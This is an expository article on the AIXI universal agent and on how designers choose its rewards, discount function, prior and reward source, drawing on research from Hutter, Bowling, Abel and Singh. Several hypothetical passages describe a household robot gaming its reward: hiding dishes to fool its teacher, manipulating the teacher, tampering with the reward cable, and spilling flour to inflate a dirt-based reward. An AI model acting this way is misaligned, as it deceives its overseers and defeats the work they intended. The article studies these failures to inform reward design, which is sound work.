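# Choosing the reward and the time preference of a universal agent so that it does what its designers intend

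## The agent and the choices left to its designers

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that acts in an unknown world to maximize its expected reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 by combining two older theories. Sequential decision theory picks the best action when the probabilities of its outcomes are known, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction supplies those probabilities when they are not. AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns from a numerical reward. It is the standard example of a universal agent, one whose definition is meant to make it do well in every computable environment.

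The definition fixes how the agent learns and plans. Its designers choose what to reward, how large the rewards should be, and how much a later reward should count relative to an earlier one. The same formula can yield a useful, useless or dangerous robot, depending on these choices.

### The cycle, and a robot to picture it with

The agent interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment, meaning whatever receives the action, returns an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. The sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far is the history, and the agent may use all of it to choose its next action.

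In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) imagined AIXI controlling a humanoid robot like Honda's ASIMO. The agent's observations are camera images, microphone signals and other sensor readings, and its actions drive a loudspeaker and the motors in the robot's limbs. He suggested that the reward should combine the robot's "well-being", such as its battery level and the condition of its body parts, with reward and punishment from one or more human teachers.

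Formally, the agent and the environment are almost symmetric, since each is a machine that reads what the other writes. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, broke the symmetry by splitting the agent's input into an observation and a reward. He did so because people will eventually be the environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". Designers express what they want through the reward, but the environment writes the reward along with the rest of the agent's input, and much of the later trouble starts with this.

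### The formula in one line

In its simplest version, for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ cycles, AIXI chooses its action in cycle $k$ as follows:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, and $q$ is a program for it. Each $q$ is a candidate for the environment and produces observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. The condition under the last sum admits only programs whose output agrees with everything the agent has received so far and with the future being considered. All of AIXI's learning happens through this condition, which permanently excludes any program that predicts a wrong observation or reward.

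Many programs are consistent with the robot's history at any time, and each has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 13, and the robot has one cycle left. The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. Under the shorter program, sweeping the floor earns a reward of 1 and walking to the charger earns nothing. Under the longer one, sweeping earns nothing and walking to the charger earns 5. The expected reward is then 8/9 for sweeping and 5/9 for walking to the charger, so the robot sweeps. A large enough reward can outweigh a low probability of receiving it. If walking to the charger earned 10 under the longer program, its expected reward would be 10/9 and the robot would choose it, even though that program's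 probability would still be only 1/9.

The square bracket holds the sum of all rewards from now to the end of the agent's life. Hutter used chess to illustrate why the agent should maximize the whole sum. The environment gives a reward only at the end of a won game, so an agent that maximized only the next reward would play very badly.

In the row of maxima and sums on the left, each sum averages over what the environment might send next, and each maximum picks the best action at that point. They follow the order of events because the agent sees the environment's response to each action before choosing the next. Suppose the charger has two switches, equally likely to be the only one that works, and a lamp shows which one does. A robot that had to choose all its actions in advance would get its charge half the time, but one that looks at the lamp first would get it every time. The formula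 gives the second robot the full value of the charge, because the maximum over switches is inside the average over what the lamp might show.

### The universal prior, and why nobody can run the agent

The weights in the last sum amount to a starting belief about the world, the universal prior. Behind it stands a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million ones in a row have a low complexity, while a random string has no description much shorter than itself. The same measure applies to environments, and a common way to write AIXI's belief is as a weighted mixture of all of them:

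$$\xi=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu,\qquad w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}$$

Here $\nu$ ranges over environments, including stochastic ones, and $\xi$ is the resulting prediction. If the true environment $\mu$ is computable, Solomonoff's theory guarantees that the total squared error of the predictions stays below a bound proportional to $K(\mu)$. Because this total is finite over infinite time, the errors converge to zero.

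That guarantee covers only the actions the agent takes. As Hutter pointed out, the predictions need not converge for actions it leaves untried, so the agent may never learn what rewards those actions would have brought. In addition, some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of what comes next may add up to less than one. The missing part is called the semimeasure loss. It is often interpreted as a chance of death, and it becomes important once rewards can be negative.

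AIXI cannot be computed, because finding its exact weights requires knowing which programs will ever produce the required output, and no general method can determine that. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI in its usual form is not limit-computable either, correcting Hutter's earlier claim. An agent is limit-computable if a program could give provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one, though without any sign that they have settled. One obstacle for AIXI is that no procedure can reliably tell when two actions have exactly the same value. An agent that accepts an action within a small margin of the best is limit-computable, if its value is also defined carefully.

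Nobody can run AIXI, but researchers still use it as a standard and build on it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, treat it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. No agent gets a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, although another agent may well do better in any single environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "theoretical gold standard" for a single learning agent. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI before presenting a universal agent that works without a model of the environment, and *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) takes AIXI as the idealized optimizer in its analysis of an agent that sometimes hands control to a mentor. Because AIXI is incomputable, researchers also work on practical approximations, which *The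 World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) names as a key area of interest. One of these, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned Pac-Man and a simple form of poker from scratch, without being given the rules.

AIXI is also useful for studying the choice of rewards because it has unlimited computing power and forgets nothing. A designer who dislikes what it does cannot blame weak planning or a poor memory, and has to look at the reward, the time preference or the prior. But Genewein and colleagues note that because this idealized agent is incomputable, it is missing from its own list of possible environments and so cannot consider itself as part of the world it acts on. They also concede that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

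### Rewards over an open-ended life

A fixed lifetime $m$ is awkward when nobody knows how long the robot will run. The more general definition multiplies each reward by a weight before adding. For a way of acting $\pi$ (a policy, which assigns an action to every history) in an environment $\nu$, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write the value as

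$$V_\nu^\pi=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\;\sum_{h_{1:t}}\gamma_t\,r_t\;\nu^\pi(h_{1:t})$$

where $h_{1:t}$ is a history of $t$ cycles and $\nu^\pi(h_{1:t})$ its probability. In words, the value is the expected size of $\sum_t \gamma_t r_t$. The weights $\gamma_t$ form the discount function. None of them may be negative, and together they must add up to a finite number. With bounded rewards the total is then finite too: if the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a robot that receives a reward of 1 in every cycle forever has a value of exactly 1. AIXI is the policy with the highest value when the mixture $\xi$ takes the place of $\nu$. The fixed lifetime survives as a special case, with weights of 1 up to cycle $m$ and 0 afterwards.

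### What the designers still have to decide

Hutter presented AIXI as a theory without adjustable parameters and saw the horizon as its only significant arbitrary element. This is fair as a claim about knowledge of the world, since nobody has to tell the agent which environment it is in. But Hutter also wrote in his introduction that in the problem of AI we generally know neither the environment nor the utility function, the rule that would rate outcomes as better or worse. The universal prior deals with the unknown environment, but whoever sends the reward must still decide how to rate outcomes.

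The AIXI formula represents the reward only by the symbol $r_k$, so it leaves open the designers' largest choice, which is what to reward. AIXI will treat a teacher's mark, a battery reading and a random number in the same way if it receives each as the reward.

A second choice is the set of possible rewards, which papers define differently. Hutter assumed rewards between zero and some maximum; five years later he gave the example of chess with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Leike and Hutter set the range from 0 to 1, remarking that multiplying all rewards by a constant or adding a constant to each doesn't change the best policy. This requires the probabilities to add up to one. In AIXI's mixture they do not, so a designer cannot assume that rewards from −1 to 0 will produce the same behaviour as rewards from 0 to 1.

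The designers must also supply a lifetime or a discount function. This determines the effective horizon, the number of steps ahead within which half of the remaining weight lies. Genewein and colleagues state that the trade-off between early and late rewards has no unique optimal solution for tasks without a fixed end.

The choice of universal machine $U$ can strongly affect the agent's behaviour, although it changes every complexity by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter that runs one machine's programs on another. Because this constant appears in an exponent, an interpreter of 1,000 bits can change the weight of an environment by a factor of up to $2^{1000}$, and a robot's whole working life may be too short to make up for that. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) note in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that simplicity depends on the language of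 description, and that a suitable choice of machine can spread the universal prior in any way over sequences of a given finite length. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* discusses the worst known case, the "dogmatic prior", under which the agent starts out nearly certain that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring a reward of zero forever. If that policy is to stand still, and standing still earns a little more than zero, the robot never moves and so never collects the observation that would correct it. The dogmatic prior is strong evidence against Hutter's 2007 view that the choice of machine is an unimportant detail.

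The designers must also choose the sets of possible actions and observations. Any sufficiently large sets will work in principle, but a robot with a camera will then have to learn to see before it can learn anything else.

### Goal, reward and signal

The intended goal, the reward and the signal are three different things. The goal is the state of the world that the designers want, such as a clean kitchen and a robot in working order. The reward is the number that the designers' rule or the teacher's judgement assigns to represent this goal. The signal is the number that reaches the agent through the reward channel, the physical path from the judge or sensor to the agent's input. The reward and the signal are equal as long as the channel works, so one word can refer to both. In the formula, $r_k$ is always the signal.

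Hutter gave no proportions for his robot, so suppose that the battery level counts for 0.2 of the reward and the teacher's mark for 0.8, with both running from 0 to 1. The battery is half full on each of three days. On the first day, the robot cleans the kitchen and the teacher gives full marks, so the robot receives a reward of 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. On the second, the robot shuts the dirty dishes in a cupboard. The teacher sees bare worktops and gives full marks again, so the robot receives 0.9 without having done what the teacher wanted. On the third, the teacher notices the hidden dishes and gives zero. The reward should be 0.1, but a faulty cable transmits full marks, so the signal the robot receives is 0.9. The sum that AIXI maximizes includes the same 0.9 for all three days.

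Both gaps can arise even when the designers are careful. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* identifies the first as most dangerous in novel situations, where a reward that used to match the designers' intent may no longer do so. The second can arise without an accident, because an agent that can manipulate physical objects may be able to reach the cable that carries its reward (reward tampering).

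The designers must therefore choose what the battery gauge and the teacher contribute to the robot's reward, on what scale, and how much next year's rewards count relative to today's, so that the behaviour they want has the highest value. The robot should do its work, charge itself in time, and leave the teacher and the cable alone. It also has to survive long enough to learn this. Hutter observed that a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop, with a reward of zero from then on. If the teacher's marks were its only reward, they would have given it no warning. He concluded that such a robot cannot start from scratch and needs some built-in ability to keep itself going.

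## Checking that the goal can be expressed as a sum of rewards

AIXI ranks possible futures by a discounted sum of rewards. If no such sum can rank them the way the designers do, adjusting the rewards and discounts will not help, so the designers should check that one can before choosing them. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that this problem never arises. His reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to the "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal".

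*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and every goal can be expressed as a sum of rewards, then anyone who builds a good enough reward maximizer has built AI. The second premise is the reward hypothesis. The paper works out which goals it holds for, rather than confirming or refuting it.

### Five conditions on a goal

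Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a ranking of histories and of gambles whose outcomes are histories. They prove that a ranking can be expressed by a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest observation and action, if and only if it obeys five axioms. Four of the axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory.

Completeness requires the person who holds the goal to prefer one of any two gambles or be indifferent between them. Suppose a woman cannot decide whether to spend Sunday with her father or her daughter. If she were indifferent, adding a free lunch to one option would settle it. If the lunch changes nothing, she has no ranking, and the designers of a robot that plans her Sundays would have to make one up.

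Transitivity rules out preferences that run in a circle. A man looking for a flat may prefer a sunny one to a cheap one, the cheap one to one near his office, and the one near his office to the sunny one. No numbers assigned to the three flats can represent these preferences, because the number for the sunny flat would have to be larger than itself. Most people who notice such a circle in their own preferences would want to break it.

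Independence requires that a person who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C. Goals with a quota can violate this. Suppose a household allows its robot to break one plate in ten days on average. Fast cleaning is worth 10 a day and breaks a plate one day in five, while slow cleaning is worth 5 a day and breaks none. Fast cleaning exceeds the quota, so the household prefers slow cleaning. If a coin toss each morning decides between the two, the robot breaks a plate one day in ten, which the quota allows, and the cleaning is worth 7.5 a day on average. The household prefers this to slow cleaning every day, so mixing each option half and half with slow cleaning has reversed its preference. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this form to show that goals that maximize one quantity subject to a limit on the average of another can violate independence.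 Designers can often achieve the purpose of a quota by subtracting a fixed penalty for each broken plate instead. With a penalty of 25, fast and slow cleaning are both worth 5 a day.

The continuity axiom requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A parent who says that no convenience is worth any risk to a child's life rejects this, since no chance of the child's death would be small enough. But the same parent will probably drive the child to a birthday party, accepting a small risk for an afternoon's fun, so parents' behavior fits the axiom better than their stated views do.

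Bowling and colleagues introduced the fifth axiom, which they call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. When the same step $t$ is added to the front of two histories, the difference in their values must be multiplied by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, which may depend on the step but not on the two histories. A household that dislikes eating the same dinner twice in a row breaks the axiom, because it prefers rice after pasta and pasta after rice. The axiom allows yesterday's dinner to narrow or close the gap between rice and pasta, but not to reverse their order.

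A ranking that passes all five tests has a utility $u$ that satisfies

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t\cdot h$ is the history $h$ with the step $t$ in front. The utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest, and repeating this for each step turns the utility into a discounted sum of rewards.

Psychologists have found many ways people violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of people pursuing it. This is a fair answer for the man looking for a flat, who would probably correct himself. But wanting a different dinner from yesterday's is not a mistake, and a sensible goal like this can violate the fifth axiom, which limits how a reward can depend on the past.

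### What a reward on the current state misses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) showed that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. They found such tasks whether the task was stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. Their simplest example is a robot on a grid that may choose any direction but must always move in that direction. The state records only the robot's position, so a reward based on the state and the next move cannot depend on the direction of earlier moves.

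Another of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. To see why this fails, picture a robot that cleans the kitchen and then the hall. It can sweep or mop in each, and its owners want one room swept and the other mopped, no matter which. Let $s_K$ and $m_K$ be the rewards for sweeping and mopping the kitchen, and $s_H$ and $m_H$ those for the hall. Then

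$$(s_K+m_H)+(m_K+s_H)=(s_K+s_H)+(m_K+m_H)$$

The left side is the total value of the two plans the owners want, and the right side is the total value of the two they do not want. Because the totals are equal, at least one wanted plan is worth no more than an unwanted one. Discounting does not change this, because it multiplies both rewards for the hall by the same weight.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues tested small environments, typically with four states and three actions, drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The researchers also gave fast algorithms that find a Markov reward for a task or report that there is none. But the algorithms work only when the environment is known, and even if a task can be expressed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works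 in all of them. This would be a problem for the designers of a universal agent, who do not know which environment it will face.

The difficulty with the two rooms disappears if the reward can depend on the past. The owners can give a reward of 1 when the robot finishes the hall, provided it used the other tool in the kitchen. In the general rule from Bowling and colleagues, the reward for a step $t$ after a history $h$ is the change in utility, $u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$. The first four axioms are then enough for the goal to be expressed as a sum of rewards. The same rule works in every environment because the ranking is of histories.

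Designers who are averse to risk may need the same remedy. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and may then choose to receive 0 or 1. If the designers dislike variation strongly enough, they want the agent to choose whatever brings the total to 1. The right choice depends on the first amount, so the reward for the second amount must also depend on the first.

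Abel and colleagues left out rewards that depend on the whole history because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that learning a reward for each is hopeless in practice. Bowling and colleagues add that computing such a reward may require a complete memory. AIXI has a complete memory, and its candidate environments may use the whole history to produce the next reward. The problem remains for a robot in a real kitchen, because the teacher who gives the rewards must also remember the history.

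Even a reward that depends on the agent's whole history cannot express a goal about what the agent would have done in situations that never occur. Abel and colleagues give a task in which the required policy differs from a forbidden one only in a state that neither ever reaches. Both policies produce the same history, so they earn the same reward.

### Turning a utility function into rewards

Rewarding an agent for changes in utility requires every unfinished history to have a utility. Designers may instead have a utility function $u$ defined only on complete, infinite histories. They can still express $u$ as a sum of step-by-step rewards if it is continuous. Under the definition Wyeth and Hutter use, $u$ is continuous if the lowest and highest utilities still possible both approach the history's final utility as the history unfolds.

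Let $u_t$ be the least utility still possible after step $t$, and $u_0$ the least possible at the start. Each step can only exclude futures, so $u_t$ never falls. At every step, pay the agent the increase:

$$p_t=u_t-u_{t-1}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{n}p_t=u_n-u_0$$

The first $n$ rewards add up to $u_n-u_0$ because the intermediate terms cancel. Since $u$ is continuous, $u_n$ approaches the utility of the whole history, so the total reward is that utility minus $u_0$. Every history has the same $u_0$, so subtracting it does not affect any choice.

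Suppose the designers want the robot to go as long as possible before it first breaks a plate. They assign a utility of $1-2^{-n}$ to a history with $n$ days before the first accident, and 1 to a history without any. At the start, the robot might break a plate on the first day, so $u_0=0$. After one good day, the worst remaining case is an accident on the second, so $u_1=1/2$ and the robot receives a reward of 1/2. The second and third good days bring rewards of 1/4 and 1/8. If the robot then breaks a plate on day four, it has collected 7/8, which equals the assigned utility of $1-2^{-3}$, and it receives nothing more. The reward depends on the whole past, because a day without an accident brings no reward if the robot has already broken a plate.

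The scheme can fail completely if the utility function is not continuous. For example, if the utility is 1 for never breaking a plate and 0 otherwise, $u_t$ stays at 0 because an accident always remains possible, so even a robot that never breaks a plate receives no reward. Some discontinuous utility functions also have no optimal policy.

Rewarding the robot for increases in its score, rather than for the score itself, also removes a reason to delay. Suppose a job ends when the kitchen is clean, and the robot receives its current score as a reward every day. Leaving the kitchen half clean for ten days, at 0.5 a day, gives a total reward of 5, while finishing on the first day gives 1. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents for long visual tasks, proves that a reward for progress totals zero whenever the agent returns to its starting state only if the reward for each step is some score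 after the step minus the same score before it.

For each payment to count in full after discounting, the designers must send $r_t=p_t/\gamma_t$. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the robot receives exactly 1 for every day up to the first accident. With weights of 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, the reward has to double daily, reaching 1,024 on day ten and eventually exceeding any bound the designers set. A different payment schedule would not keep the reward bounded, because after $t$ good days, utility of $2^{-t}$ is still at stake, while the remaining weights add up to only a third of $4^{-t}$.

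In other cases the designers can stay within the bound by spreading the reward over later days. Suppose the utility of repairing a dripping tap on day $T$ is $1/T$, and the discount weights are $\gamma_t=1/(t(t+1))$. A single reward on the day of the repair would have to be $T+1$, which is 11 on day ten. But the weights from day $T$ onwards add up to $1/T$, so a reward of 1 on each of those days has the same total value, provided that the robot keeps running to receive them.

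### Goals that may not fit the real numbers

All these constructions use real numbers, and Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, argued that real numbers cannot express every goal. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that any positive number, added to itself enough times, exceeds any other number. He considered a robot surgeon that could carry out any of an endless series of bad procedures. Each is significantly worse than the one before, yet all are significantly better than killing the patient. Suppose "significantly" means a difference of at least 1 in reward, and the procedures earn −1, −2, −3 and so on. Whatever penalty the designers choose for killing the patient, some later procedure will have a larger one.

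A very large finite penalty or prize cannot always replace an infinite one. Alexander gave an example with two buttons. A red button always gives a reward of 1, and a blue one gives an infinite reward, but only on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th press and so on. If the designers replace the infinite reward with 1,000,000, the agent will eventually stop pressing the blue button. After press 1,048,576, it would need another 1,048,576 presses to get the next million, and the same number of presses on the red button would give more. The designers could raise the prize each time, but Alexander objected that they would then be writing the right actions into the reward by hand, which is possible only in an environment simple enough for them to understand completely.

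His argument needs an infinite series of outcomes. A robot with a fixed lifetime and finitely many possible actions and inputs has only finitely many histories, so real numbers can always represent their ranking. For example, if the robot can press a button a million times in its life, a blue prize of 1,000,001 is worth more than all the reward it could get from the red button.

An agent that calculates exactly can correctly rank even an infinite series of ever worse procedures. The surgeon's procedures could earn −1/2, −3/4, −7/8 and so on, with −2 for killing the patient. The differences become tiny, with only 1/2048 between the tenth and eleventh procedures, and they matter once the surgeon has to weigh a worse procedure against a small change in the risk of death. The problem arises only if the designers refuse any exchange rate between the two. If they accept one, continuity holds, and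 von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies real numbers that express their whole ranking.

Designers who consider a harm infinitely bad could use a list of numbers as the reward. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 theorem that a ranking satisfying all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except continuity can still be represented by a utility in the form of a list. The agent compares the first entries and looks at the next only if they are equal. In the paper's example, an agent gives up a high reward to take a safer route, and goes for the higher reward only where two routes are equally safe. Under the universal prior such ties would hardly ever occur, because almost any action has some small probability of leading to disaster and these probabilities will rarely be exactly equal. A surgeon built on AIXI with this kind of list would minimize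 the risk of death and practically never consider pain or cost. Few hospitals would want such a surgeon, and I doubt that many designers who call a harm infinitely bad would accept an agent that behaves this way.

Alexander suggested giving the agent comparisons between actions instead of numerical rewards, or taking rewards from a richer number system. He considered the surreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities, the most promising, but hesitated to call them practical. He was arguing against the claim that ordinary reinforcement learning can lead to an agent able to attempt any task, including ranking mathematical theories by their strength. His argument is much less of a concern for designers who want an agent to do an ordinary task, such as cleaning a kitchen.

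### What expressibility leaves open

Designers of a universal agent rarely have a goal that can't be expressed as a sum of rewards. If they can rank histories consistently and are willing to trade one good against another, they can usually find rewards whose sum gives the same ranking, though they may have to choose a discount function that makes this possible.

None of these results supplies the ranking itself. Abel and colleagues repeat an earlier remark about how hard it is to choose a sensible penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork, and a household robot's reward has to include thousands of such penalties. Wyeth, introducing his work with Hutter in *AIXI with general utility functions*, wrote that he did not imagine it would be easy to write down a utility function that is both safe and useful.

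A correct ranking is also of little use if whoever gives the reward cannot tell the histories apart, like the teacher who did not know about the dishes in the cupboard.

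## Deciding where the reward comes from, and what pain in animals suggests

Once the designers can rank histories, a person or device still has to turn the ranking into a number and send it to the robot in every cycle. The number can come from a human teacher, from sensors that monitor the robot's own condition, or from an instrument that measures the robot's work. Hutter proposed combining a teacher with sensors for his humanoid robot, and he had earlier considered rewarding a robot for how well it solves its task. Each source gives AIXI a different number to maximize, and each fails in a different way.

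### A teacher, a battery gauge or a measure of the work

A teacher can judge things that no instrument measures, such as whether a guest felt welcome. Hutter expected AIXI to learn even from crude teachers, provided that their rewards tend to favor better behavior. For early training, he recommended simple tasks and a positive reward for about the better half of the robot's attempts, a split that makes each reward as informative as possible. If a teacher praises only one attempt in a hundred, the robot learns very little from the other ninety-nine.

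When a teacher provides the reward, AIXI tries to get high marks. If the teacher goes on holiday and gives no marks, the robot has no reason to clean unless it expects an inspection afterwards. A robot that has found a way to mislead or manipulate the teacher receives high marks, so the marks will not reveal the failure. People discover it later, often by accident, such as when someone opens the cupboard and finds the dirty dishes.

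Sensors of the robot's own condition work continuously and respond before a disaster. If the reward rises and falls with the battery level, the robot loses a little reward with every per cent of charge it uses, so it can quickly learn to visit the charger. But the reward then depends only on the charge and not on the work the charge is for, so when this design fails, the robot sits idle.

The robot's behaviour therefore depends heavily on how much the battery counts. Suppose, as before, that the battery counts for 0.2 of the reward and the teacher's mark for 0.8. On a day of cleaning, the battery averages 0.6 and the teacher gives 0.9, so the robot receives 0.12 + 0.72 = 0.84. A day on the charger brings 0.2. If the weights are swapped, cleaning brings 0.66 and charging brings 0.8, so the robot never leaves the charger. A strict teacher can cause the same behaviour under the original weights.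 If clumsy first attempts at cleaning get a mark below 0.1, they bring less than 0.2, and a robot that expects no better marks will stay on the charger.

An automatic measure of the task does not depend on the teacher's limited attention, but the robot may be able to raise its reward without doing what its designers intend. Suppose the robot weighs the dirt it sweeps up and receives a reward of 1 for every 10 grams. On an ordinary day it collects 50 grams and receives 5. If it empties a one-kilogram bag of flour onto the floor and sweeps that up, it receives 100. Anyone who checks only the records will think the robot cleaned unusually well that day, unless they look at the kitchen or notice that the flour is missing.

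Rewarding the task can also make the robot look after itself. Hutter pointed out that a robot with failing hardware does worse work and earns less reward, so a reward maximizer has a reason to maintain its body. But its battery may run out before it discovers this. According to Hutter, animals solve the same problem with reflexes and other innate behaviour, an internal reward tied to the condition of their organs, and a protected childhood. Lower animals rely more on reflexes, while humans rely more on a protected childhood. An engineer can imitate each of these solutions. The robot could return to the charger automatically when its battery falls to 20 per cent, the battery level could be part of the reward, or a person could recharge the robot during its first months. Of the three, the internal reward is the one relevant to the designers' choice of reward, and in animals it takes the form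 of pain, hunger and pleasure.

### Pain and pleasure as a reward signal

An animal's reward signals always arise inside the animal, for example in its dopamine system, a network of nerve cells that responds to rewards. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, therefore count most of the animal's body as part of the environment, and only the part that learns and decides as the agent. They call it seriously misleading to place the source of reward in the outside world, though it is natural to think of fire as punishing an animal and of food as rewarding it.

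| In the robot | In an animal |
|---|---|
| Agent | The part of the brain that learns and decides |
| Environment | The outside world and the rest of the body |
| Teacher or sensor | Pain receptors, taste buds and the brain circuits that evaluate their signals |
| Reward channel | The nerve pathways from these circuits to the part that learns |
| Reward | How good or bad the signal is |
| Designers | Natural selection |
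| Intended goal | Reproductive success |

Animals feel pleasure in eating and pain from injury because these feelings helped their ancestors to reproduce. Natural selection has no intentions, and it designed these feelings only in the sense that animals whose pains and pleasures led them to have more offspring passed on the genes for those feelings. Reproductive success itself is not part of the reward, since no receptor detects how many descendants an animal has.

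The psychologist Clark Hull explained much of this with needs. In his theory, a physical deficit such as hunger or thirst produces a drive, and an animal learns to repeat whatever reduces the drive. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) turned the idea into homeostatic reinforcement learning, named after homeostasis, the body's regulation of its temperature, water and so on. The reward in their model is a reduction in the body's deviation from a set point. With a single need, whose current level is $h_t$ and whose set point is $h^*$, this can be written as

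$$D_t=|h^*-h_t|,\qquad r_t=D_t-D_{t+1}$$

Suppose the set point for the robot's battery is 80 per cent. Charging from 50 to 70 reduces the deviation from 30 to 10 and earns a reward of 20. Charging from 70 to 90 earns nothing, because the battery goes from 10 points too low to 10 points too high. If the reward were proportional to the battery level, as Hutter suggested, both charges would earn a reward. A set point is better for anything the robot can have too much of, such as heat.

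Whether this reward works depends on the time preference. Over a fixed lifetime without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel, and the total is the first deviation minus the last. A robot with this reward could spend its whole life at 5 per cent charge and fill its battery on the last day. If each weight is instead a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, the total becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D_t$$

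The robot cannot change $D_0$, so it does best by keeping the discounted sum of its deviations as small as possible, which is what its designers wanted.

Needs do not explain everything that animals find rewarding. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe hungry rats that would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and rats that crossed an electrified grid to reach a new one. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Evolution seems to have made exploring rewarding in itself, rather than leaving animals to learn its appeal because it led to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that connection. A learned reward also fades unless the original reward keeps following it, while the appeal of exploring lasts. A robot rewarded only for reaching set points would stop doing anything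 once it had reached them all.

### Why the best reward may differ from the goal

It may seem odd that natural selection should reward an animal for looking out of a window. Singh, Lewis and Barto explained how this can happen by separating the reward that a learner maximizes from the fitness by which its designer judges it. The optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

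$$r^*=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

Here $A(r)$ is a particular learner with the reward $r$, $E$ is an environment drawn from a range $P$, $h$ is the history of the learner's life in $E$, and $F(h)$ is its fitness. Everything except $r$ is fixed, including how well the learner learns.

In their first experiment, the learner lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. It could not eat while thirsty, and after drinking it became thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 per step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being neither, and 1 for being only thirsty.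 This function penalized thirst in a hungry learner by 0.04, even though thirst was not part of the fitness measure.

Every reward function that beat the best one based on eating alone had such a penalty, but penalties much above or below 0.04 did worse. Some rewards kept the learner free of thirst far more often than the best one did, but the learner then ate too little. A designer who adds a reward for a useful step toward the goal can easily make that reward too large.

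A second experiment used boxes that held food, which escaped unless the learner ate it one step after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the learner's 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box slightly attractive even when it was empty, so the learner practised opening boxes and already knew where they were and how to open them when food appeared. A learner rewarded only for eating had to start learning this at step 10,000.

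The largest difference came in the later work by Singh and colleagues. A bird searched for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. Whenever the bird ate the worm, it reappeared at the end of another corridor. The bird could see the worm only when they were on the same square. When rewarded only for eating, the bird ate an average of 1.086 worms in 10,000 steps, against 60.51 for a bird that moved at random. The rewarded bird got stuck because it kept expecting the worm where it had found one before. The best reward weighted eating at 0.147 and actions the bird had not recently taken in the same place at 0.989. With this reward, the bird ate 408.70 worms.

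The bird needed the second reward because it had no memory of which corridors it had just searched. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, compared it with an agent that remembered them. Over 200,000 steps, that agent ate about 0.115 worms per step and the curious bird about 0.075, so curiosity made up for much of the missing memory but not all of it. They also let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. The extra reward often helped a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two more steps ahead. When the bird could plan eight or more steps ahead, enough to reach the worm from anywhere, the extra reward did not help. They conjectured that an agent without limits needs no reward other than its designer's own.

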